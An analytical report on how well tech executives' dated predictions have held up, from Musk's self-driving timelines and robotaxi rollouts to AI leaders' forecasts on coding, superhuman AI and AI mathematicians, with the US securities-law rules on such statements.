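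### What a wrong date costs in US law

Investors in the United States can sue a company that misleads them, but since 1995 a "safe harbour" has protected many statements about the future, including management's plans for its products. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, private investors cannot win damages over such a statement if any one of these is true:

- The speaker identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ.
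- It was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to investors.
- The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

An executive on stage need only say that the statement is forward-looking and that results might differ materially, and refer listeners to a document with the full warnings. The statute also doesn't require the executive to update a date that has started to look doubtful.

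The protection applies only to private lawsuits and to companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing IPOs. A rule developed by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, also protects statements that come with careful warnings. Every federal circuit has adopted it in some form, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable. Even so, an executive has a legal reason to be more careful with dates before an IPO than after it. Rogelberg's headline ties Altman's and Amodei's softer statements on jobs to their companies' IPO plans, but the article doesn't show that the plans caused the change.

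Vague optimism has a separate defence in US courts, which call it "puffery" and dismiss claims over it on the theory that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In the ruling that Electrek quotes, the judge classed both "aspirationally by the end of the year" and "aiming to release" the technology that year as puffery. The wording from which listeners learn least about the odds is therefore also the safest in court. Electrek, whose article is openly hostile to Musk, remarks that he celebrated a finding that reasonable investors wouldn't believe him.

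A missed target isn't fraud in itself either. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a suit over Tesla's failure to meet its production projections for the Model 3. He wrote that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

### The Tesla investors' suit

The best test of these rules for an AI prediction is a suit that Tesla investors brought in 2023. They alleged that between 2019 and 2023 Tesla and Musk misled them about how safe the company's self-driving technology was, what it could do and when it would be ready. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that the safe harbour covered many of the statements, and that most of the others were too general or not false at the time.

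The investors appealed and lost again in December 2025, in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a decision that sets no precedent. The judges considered eight statements about the timeline and called at least four of them opinions. An opinion isn't grounds for a claim just because it turns out to be wrong. The investors could have succeeded by alleging facts showing that Musk didn't honestly believe his stated opinions, but they had not shown that he doubted full autonomy was *possible* on his timeline. A speaker can easily meet that standard, since a person can honestly think something is possible and give it a 5% chance.

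The investors also cited letters Tesla had sent to California regulators in late 2020 and early 2021. The judges said these letters couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had confirmed to the regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", but it had never told them that his timeline was impossible.

The investors also needed evidence that Musk had intended fraud or been extremely reckless. He had sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during the period (Insurance Journal, 2024). At the appeal hearing, the investors argued that he had clearly needed a higher share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges thought the Twitter purchase was evidence against intent, because it gave him an innocent reason to sell, and he had sold after the bad news came out. Tesla's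 repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned also counted in his favour.

By January 2026 the panel had refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The courts ruled only that the complaint did not allege enough, not that Musk's dates were reasonable. The case never reached a trial where the investors could have compared those dates with Tesla's internal schedules.

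Another investor sued in Texas in August 2025. CFO Dive reports that her suit covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and June 2025, and that she accuses Tesla's executives of hiding significant risks in the technology. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

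The Ninth Circuit also decertified a class action by car buyers who said Tesla had led them to believe that its cars could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

### Whether executives know more than outsiders

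Marcus argues that the heads of big technology companies have realised they can make promises without consequence. He notes that Tesla's shares trade at nearly 400 times its earnings, credits this to Musk's skill at hype, and thinks Altman, Amodei and Suleyman are using the same tactic. He would like newspapers to print a speaker's conflicts of interest and past record beside each prediction, and to consult independent experts more often.

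The Tesla rulings mostly support Marcus on legal costs, but "nothing" is too strong, because Tesla has spent years in court and in 2024 also faced Justice Department and SEC investigations into its self-driving claims. The share price is weaker evidence, because investors may value Tesla highly for reasons unrelated to Musk's dates. Marcus's examples are also a selection of failures, so they can't show how often executives are right.

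Cheap promises matter because of what they do to a listener's odds. Suppose a listener gives an AI system a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and then an executive announces that it will. If executives would say this 90% of the time whether or not the system was on its way, the announcement is worthless and the listener should stay at 20%. If they would say it 90% of the time when the system was coming but only 30% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to

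(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The case for listening to executives is that they are closer to the second situation. They see models months before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. An outsider who judges by last year's products may be relying on outdated information.

The thesis students had both of these advantages, since they could see their own drafts and controlled their own time, but they still finished three weeks late on average. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who predicted they would take longer usually did. A supervisor who knew the usual delay could have added it to each predicted date to get a decent forecast. Executives' dates could likewise be much too early and still informative. But the correlation was only 0.36 for the school projects in the second experiment, so a supervisor couldn't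 rely on this adjustment for every kind of task.

Inside knowledge should also help more with some predictions than others. An executive who has tested an unreleased model knows a lot about the next product, less about the one after it, and perhaps no more than anyone else about how employers will react. Altman had early access to some of the world's best models when he overestimated how quickly entry-level jobs would disappear. He says he changed his mind partly because he tried having an AI answer his emails and Slack messages, then went back to answering them himself.

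Several kinds of evidence could settle how much executives know:

| Evidence | If their dates carry inside information | If their dates are cheap promises |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and well-informed outsiders give probabilities for the same events on the same day | The executives get better Brier scores | The executives do no better, or do worse |
| One executive dates several events | The events with nearer dates happen first, even if all are late | The order of the dates predicts little |
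| An executive moves a date earlier | A surprisingly strong model often follows | A share sale or funding round often follows |
| Internal schedules become public | They match what the executive said | They show later dates |

The third test is hard to run because companies tend to raise money just before or after they release a strong model. Internal schedules would be the most direct evidence that an executive didn't believe a public date, but companies rarely publish them. An anonymous survey of employees who have used the same unreleased models would be a reasonable substitute. If they gave the same dates as their chief executive, the executive probably believes those dates, though they could still be wrong because a whole team can share the planning fallacy.

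Comparing probabilities is the most practical of these tests if someone records every prediction in advance instead of collecting the memorable ones later. Scoring the predictions might not make executives less optimistic, because the students who knew that researchers would check their dates were as late as the others. But listeners would learn from the scores how much to correct the predictions.

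## Driverless cars: the record of "next year"

Driverless cars are a better test of executives' timeline predictions than AGI is, because people can usually agree on whether a car has a driver. Many of the dates companies predicted for driverless cars have also passed.

### Musk's dates, 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. Most concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software Tesla sells to car owners. Despite its name, FSD still needs an attentive driver who is ready to take over, according to Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026). "Level five", which Musk mentions in the table, is the top of the industry's automation scale and means a car that can drive anywhere without human help.

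| When Musk spoke | What he said | Deadline | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | "A Tesla car next year will probably be 90-percent capable of autopilot" | End of 2015 | Driver assistance for highways |
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Driver assistance |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive |
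| November 2018 | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | End of 2019 | Driver assistance |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | No robotaxis; a small group testing supervised FSD |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | The same |
| January 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | Supervised FSD, for selected owners |
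| April 2022 | Driving as well as people do: "I think we will achieve that this year" | End of 2022 | Supervised FSD, for all North American buyers |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy is "gonna happen this year" | End of 2023 | Supervised FSD |
| October 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | End of 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with Tesla staff in the cars |
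| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | End of 2026 | Not yet due; a fleet in the low thousands in early December |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | The same two areas, with staff in the cars |

The million robotaxis predicted for 2020 were supposed to come largely from Tesla's customers, who would rent out their own cars when they weren't using them. That made the number more plausible than it sounds, because Tesla had said since 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, so in principle one software update could have converted them all. Musk expected the software to need no human oversight by the second quarter of 2020, and his main caveat was that regulators wouldn't approve it everywhere.

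The hardware also proved inadequate. Tesla has told owners of cars with its HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, that their cars can't run the unsupervised version of FSD, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). Some of those owners had already paid for FSD.

Some of Musk's dates were right. He said in June 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home that month, and one did. He said in January 2026 that production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly at first. Both predictions were about single events, a few weeks or months away, that Tesla could bring about largely by itself.

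### The odds of missing every year

Between March 2018 and September 2025, Musk made at least 17 public claims that Teslas would drive themselves, or drive better than people, by the end of the same year or the next. All 17 failed. (This leaves out demonstrations and a release he said he would "ideally" manage in 2022. It includes the Austin robotaxi service, which he had promised would be unsupervised in June 2025 and which opened that month with monitors in the cars.)

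The 17 claims were far from independent. If they had been independent, and "next year" had meant a 70% chance each time, the chance that all 17 would fail would have been 0.3¹⁷, or about 1 in 770 million. But three had the end of 2023 as their deadline, so a single delay past that date made all three fail. Six named a date in 2025. The claims also depended on the same unsolved problems, so a problem that made one year's prediction fail could easily do the same to the next.

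It is fairer to count one claim for each year that Musk named: 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025.

| What each claim meant | Chance of missing six years | Chance of missing 17, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.07% | 1 in 770 million |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1 in 131,000 |
| 10% | 53% | 17% |

The six-year figures don't depend on the years being independent, because Musk repeated the claim after each earlier deadline had passed. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 70% chance of being easy and finishing this year, and a 30% chance of being hard and taking a decade. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 30%. But the manager can honestly say "70% this year" only once, because after the first miss the manager knows the project is hard. Someone who still says 70% each year is implying that the estimate takes the earlier misses into account. If those odds are right each time, the chance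 of six misses is 0.3⁶, even if the years are closely connected.

So either Musk's odds were badly wrong or his words meant much less than they seemed to. If he meant a 10% chance, his record is unremarkable, but that is hard to reconcile with "for sure" or with his statement about the 2019 deadline, "That is not a question mark." He hedged more in later claims, saying in July 2023, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." A listener could reasonably have lowered the odds at that point, although he was still predicting it by the end of the year.

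### Tesla's service in December 2026

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service to invited passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. A human monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car with a button. Tesla began removing the monitors from some cars in January 2026, and by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

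The service reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, as The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) reports. Fort Worth and San Antonio followed in November. In all eight areas the cars carry passengers with no Tesla employee aboard. In the Bay Area every car still has a safety driver, so California treats the service like a limousine company, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

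The size of the fleet is harder to establish. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that the Texas vehicle registry listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis on 10 November, up from 42 in late May. At the end of November, Kimbal Musk, a Tesla board member and Elon's brother, said there were about 700 in Austin and roughly 1,000 in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). His total exceeds the registry's count from three weeks earlier, so either Tesla was still adding cars quickly or he was counting something else. Tesla Mag's *858 robotaxis au registre du Texas* (2026) points out that the registry, which lists the cars Tesla may run without a driver, doesn't show which ones carry passengers or whether a safety person is aboard.

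Even on the higher count, the Texas fleet is about 0.2% of the million Musk promised for 2020. But it is growing fast. Tesla's fleet had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and over a million by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). By 2 December it had passed 10 million autonomous miles, and the Austin service area had grown from roughly 20 square miles to 690 (Teslarati, *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*, 2026).

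Musk said on 3 December that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). In January 2019, Brooks wrote that a service would count as truly driverless only if no human driver was in the car "or even operating it remotely". By a strict reading of that rule, a Tesla stops being driverless whenever an employee has to move it, though most passengers would probably be satisfied with an empty driver's seat.

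### What Waymo and the carmakers promised

Musk wasn't the only executive with early dates. Many companies aimed for 2018 to 2021, and almost all of them missed.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Closest thing that happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people using self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
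| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi with no steering wheel in commercial service in 2021 | Nothing; Ford shut down its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in June 2022 | 2.2 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | A self-driving ride service open to the public later that year | Driverless rides in Phoenix in October 2020 | 3.3 |
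| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Some Austin cars without monitors in January 2026 | 4.0 |

The ratios understate the delays, because the later event was often smaller than the one the company had predicted. For example, General Motors promised robotaxis "at scale", but Cruise started with a few dozen cars at night, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024. The ratio for Musk ignores the number of cars. If we count his prediction as fulfilled only when there are a million robotaxis, the ratio is already at least 4.5.

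Waymo technically met its 2018 deadline, but with a different service from the one it had predicted. The paid service it launched in Phoenix that December had safety drivers in the cars. A few weeks later, Brooks observed that every taxi service companies had announced still had human safety drivers and accepted only a small number of carefully chosen passengers. Tesla likewise met its date in June 2025, when it opened its "unsupervised" service in Austin with a supervisor in each car.

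Waymo also announced in March 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a potential million trips a day. The words "up to" and "potential" make this claim almost impossible to refute, but read as a forecast for about 2022, it was far too early. By October 2026, Waymo had over 4,000 driverless vehicles in service and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. That is about 70,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million.

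Waymo is nevertheless the clearest success in the field. It has driven 270 million miles commercially without a driver and operates in 15 US metropolitan areas, though a CNN report, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), counts 13. In late October, Musk celebrated a week in which Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

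### Why a working demonstration gives dates that are too early

In 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". A taxi service depends on what the car does when something unusual happens, which a demonstration of an ordinary trip doesn't show. Still, anyone who had watched a prototype cross a city without help could have believed Musk's claim.

**Rare situations.** The Tesla that drove itself to a customer in June 2025 covered about 15 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A car that crashed once every 1,000 miles on average would still complete a 15-mile trip without a crash 98.5% of the time, so a flawless demonstration is almost no evidence of safety. In May 2017, Musk said that a car that worked 99.9% of the time wouldn't be good enough to sleep in, but in the same answer he predicted that people would be able to sleep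 in their cars in about two years.

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows why engineers can't easily schedule this part of the job. The company began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It has since filed two more recalls, one partly about closed freeway lanes (Asianet Newsable, *Zero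 To Sixty*).

Nobody was hurt. But roadworks are common, and even a company with more driverless experience than any of its American rivals had to start again four months after it thought it had fixed the problem. A plan drawn up in 2025 would probably not have included a second round of repairs.

**Safety evidence.** Even if the software is good enough, the company still has to prove it. If a car crashes at random, once every *r* miles on average, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a crash is e^(−*m*/*r*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about three times *r*. So to be 95% confident that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without a police-reported crash. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths takes about 250 million miles without one.

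Waymo reached that distance only in 2026, about six years after it opened to the public, and Tesla is at 10 million miles. Both companies therefore had to start carrying passengers long before they could rule out a higher death rate on mileage alone. Nonfatal crashes allow an earlier comparison. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Electrek estimated in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had one crash every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or about one every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included.

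Executives often blame regulators for delays, and Musk made many of his dates conditional on "regulatory approval". In 2016 he thought the technology was less than two years away and that regulators would take at least another year to approve it. Regulators have limited some services, as the freeway ban shows. Federal officials are also examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, since US safety standards call for a steering wheel and pedals.

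But regulation doesn't explain why Tesla was late in Texas. The state had relatively lax rules, and Tesla still kept monitors in the Austin cars until its own engineers were ready to remove them. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the main obstacles to expansion were still technical and might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027 (ABC Color, *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos*, 2026). Ten years earlier, Musk had said Tesla was close to the point where regulation would be the main obstacle.

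Musk's 2019 promise relied on the idea that a company can send new software to a million users overnight. Robotaxis have spread more slowly than software because each city also needs depots, remote staff, pick-up places and emergency crews who know how to deal with an empty car. Before the Cybercab's planned launch in Miami, for example, the fire service trained firefighters from six departments.

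Tesla's Cybercab factory doesn't run every day because it is "outpacing our deployments", Lars Moravy, the company's head of vehicle engineering, said in October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026). Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but it drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California also accounted for roughly 70% of Waymo's rides nationwide, so its other markets were still small.

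### Right direction, wrong date

Musk's defenders can say that he was right about where the technology was going and wrong only about when, and they are partly right. People who said in 2016 that cars would never drive themselves on ordinary streets were wrong, and half a million paid trips a week is a real industry. Tesla's fleet has also grown about thirtyfold in six months, so Tesla may look much less late in a few years.

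Musk also predicted how driverless cars would arrive. In 2019 he said that customers' existing Teslas would become robotaxis through a software update, wherever regulators allowed it. Tesla instead launched a company-run fleet of newer cars, confined to mapped parts of eight metropolitan areas. The first large service came from Waymo, which uses laser sensors that Musk considers unnecessary. Tesla may yet show that cameras are enough, but Musk was wrong about the method as well as the date in the rest of his 2019 plan.

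How much a wrong date matters depends on who relied on it. A city planner deciding in 2019 how many car parks to build for the 2040s lost little by believing Musk. Someone who bought a Tesla that year to earn money from it in 2020 has waited more than six years and now needs a different car to do so. At the annual meeting in December 2026, Musk agreed to let one such owner transfer FSD to a new Tesla and get a discount.

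Musk's delays vary too much for listeners to correct his dates by a fixed amount. In October 2024 he predicted unsupervised driving in Texas and California by the end of 2025. If robotaxis without monitors count, Texas was only about three weeks late, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 1.05. Unsupervised driving hasn't started in California, so the ratio there is at least 1.8. His 2015 prediction of "complete autonomy" in two years has a ratio of at least 5.5. In July 2025 he said that owners would have unsupervised FSD for personal use in some areas by the end of the year. Clubic reports that Elluswamy has since moved this to the second quarter of 2027 and limited it to the Robotaxi service areas. If Tesla meets the new date, the ratio will be about 4.

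Someone who predicted "not this year" for each of the six deadlines would have been right every time without knowing anything about cars. With the same approach, they would have been wrong about Waymo in 2020 and would not have foreseen Tesla's progress in 2026, when the company went from a few unmonitored cars in one city to eight metropolitan areas.

On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders that unsupervised FSD would work worldwide in 2027, though governments might limit where people could use it, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that he was "99%" confident. That is much bolder than what Elluswamy told investors six weeks earlier. If Musk is wrong, his Brier score for the prediction will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. But it may be hard to prove him wrong, because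 in countries that don't allow unsupervised driving, he can say that the cars would have worked. Europe had not yet voted on approving even the supervised version across the continent, and China's partial approval requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

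## AI leaders' predictions about models, agents and jobs

People still argue about whether some AI predictions came true after their deadlines passed, because claims like "writes 90% of the code" and "smarter than any human" are harder to check than whether a car has a driver. Leaders of AI companies also tend not to separate what a model can do, how much people will use it and what will happen to jobs. A model may be able to do a task years before most companies use it for that task, and those companies may then need more workers instead of fewer.

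### Amodei on 90% of the code

Asked about AI and jobs on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the world was not far from one in which AI writes 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

The 90% claim therefore had a deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The twelve-month claim can't turn out false, because he said only that it "may" happen. Most of the figures below come from Fortune (2026). The figure for start-ups comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, and Anthropic's figure for May 2026 comes from its own *When AI builds itself*.

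| Whose code | Share written by AI | 90% by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | About 29% in the US, less elsewhere (study published January 2026) | No |
| Microsoft | About 30% (April 2025) | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic | 70–90% (January 2026); over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Probably not |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | About 90% (January 2026) | Possibly |
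| A quarter of the start-ups in Y Combinator's Winter 2025 group | 95% or more | Yes |

So the claim was false for code in general, though some start-ups had passed 90% around when Amodei made it. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. Those figures are a chatbot's reading of industry surveys, not measurements, but like the GitHub study, they suggest that the overall share was below 90%.

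The dispute is mostly about Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assumed he had meant only Anthropic, which it considered the charitable reading, and still doubted the claim. Anthropic's later figures don't show whether he was right, because they cover only merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase) and "more than 80%" could be 81% or 95%. Anthropic would probably have said so if it had clearly passed 90%.

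If Amodei was right in October that Anthropic had reached 90%, the prediction took seven months instead of six, a lateness ratio of about 1.2. If Anthropic had still not reached 90% in May 2026, the ratio is above 2.3. For code in general, the ratio had passed 1.7 by January 2026, when progress was less than a third of the way to 90%.

Amodei still deserves some credit. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a "low single digits" percentage of the code merged at Anthropic. Extending that trend by six months would have given a prediction of perhaps 10%, and fifteen months later the figure was over 80%. Someone who dismissed his claim as hype would have been much further off about Anthropic than someone who believed it and added a year.

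In early 2026 Amodei defended the prediction in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He now described it as a claim about "lines of code" that had come true "at least at some places". Neither qualification appears in the 2025 transcript. He also complained that people thought he meant 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. The transcript supports him on this, because in the same 2025 answer he said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that their productivity would rise as long as AI couldn't do those parts.

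He called the share of lines a "very weak criterion", and Anthropic's own numbers support him. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer went from merging 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of them, the engineer would still write 160, which is more than before. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% before the engineer wrote fewer than 100. This calculation is rough, because the company's average share may not apply to its typical engineer, but it shows that AI can write most of the code at a company without having taken over most of the work that people used to do there. Anthropic accepts that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

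Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong under the name jessicata, marked the claim "False in the relevant sense". She doesn't think the number of lines matters, since anyone could write a script that generates millions of them. She would rather look at the AI-written share of code merged at particular big technology companies, which she expected to be under 90%. A commenter replied that Anthropic might not be the most favorable test of the claim, because a company that builds simple, repetitive apps could have AI write more of its code than one inventing something new.

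### What models can do

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026, he wrote that by the end of next year AI will do "anything digital", meaning anything that doesn't require "shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes both predictions and says that all Musk did was quietly push the date back from 2025 to 2027.

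That is nearly right. The new claim excludes physical work, but it is easier to refute because it requires AI to beat people at every digital task. It would be false if skilled people still did even one ordinary computer task better on 31 December 2027.

Musk made several other predictions. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* is the source for those from 2017 and 2026, except the August post. The 2025 prediction is in Taylor's collection.

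| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform humans at everything | Around 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | Be "smarter than any human at anything", perhaps this year and "next year for sure" | End of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
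| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

The Free Press Journal says Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking". It did shrink between 2017 and 2024, from a couple of decades to under two years. Since then it has stayed at one to two years, while the predicted date has moved from 2025 to 2027 or 2028. Musk has mostly been repeating himself, but anyone who reads only his latest statement will think he is growing more confident.

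Taylor judged the 2024 prediction "mostly false" and noted that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades well-known predictions, also counts it as a miss.

Marcus's ten tasks with Miles Brundage make a more definite test. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. In a mid-2026 post, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he put the number at "no more than two". A commenter on Taylor's review thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could already do one of them, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Marcus has a bet on these tasks, so his count isn't neutral, but nobody in this argument claims that AI has solved close to all ten.

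Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both predictions and got no answer. He wrote at the time, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the stake on the first bet to ten million. We can infer almost nothing about Musk's real odds from his silence. Someone who thinks an event is more likely than not should expect to profit from an even bet on it, but one of the richest people in the world has little reason to care about a million dollars.

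**AI mathematicians.** Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was much more accurate. In 2025 he said it was "likely" that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge "in the next one year", and world-class AI programmers within one or two. Benjamin Todd dates the mathematics forecast to July 2025 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and notes that Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

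In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions each with a million-dollar reward. By October its models had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd warns that nobody has formally validated the Millennium result yet and that doing so could take several years. If the results hold up, AI took about fourteen months to do what Schmidt expected it to do in twelve. The typical AI researcher in a survey had predicted that such a result was decades away.

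Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians is now hard to call a fantasy. But he gave no test for a "world-class mathematician", and a sceptic could say the term means someone who also chooses good problems and builds theories. His forecast about programmers runs until 2027.

**The research intern.** OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is one of the few dated goals in the industry that a company says it has reached on time, but OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result itself. OpenAI also reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Some readers would call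 that a failure, while others would expect an intern to need such help.

Ramez Naam gives a reason for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He compared benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, and found that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the usual extrapolations predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real research has fewer of those.

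Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in 2025 that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. No test can last for ever, so a scorer would have to decide what he meant. If he meant that an agent can work for months without anyone correcting it, Naam's data suggest that his prediction is on course to be wrong.

**Powerful AI.** Anthropic's prediction from 2025 is still open: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If "early" lasts until the end of March, the deadline is 31 March 2027. Anthropic listed what such a system could do:

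- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines
- use every interface available to a person who works on a computer
- reason on its own through complex tasks that take hours, days or even weeks
- interface with the physical world

A commenter on Taylor's review complained that this sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, when Anthropic's claim covers only tasks of up to a few weeks. The mathematical results support Anthropic's prediction on the Nobel item in at least one discipline, but Naam's data are evidence against its prediction on long tasks. There is no agreed test for any of the four items, so in April 2027 people will probably disagree about whether they came true.

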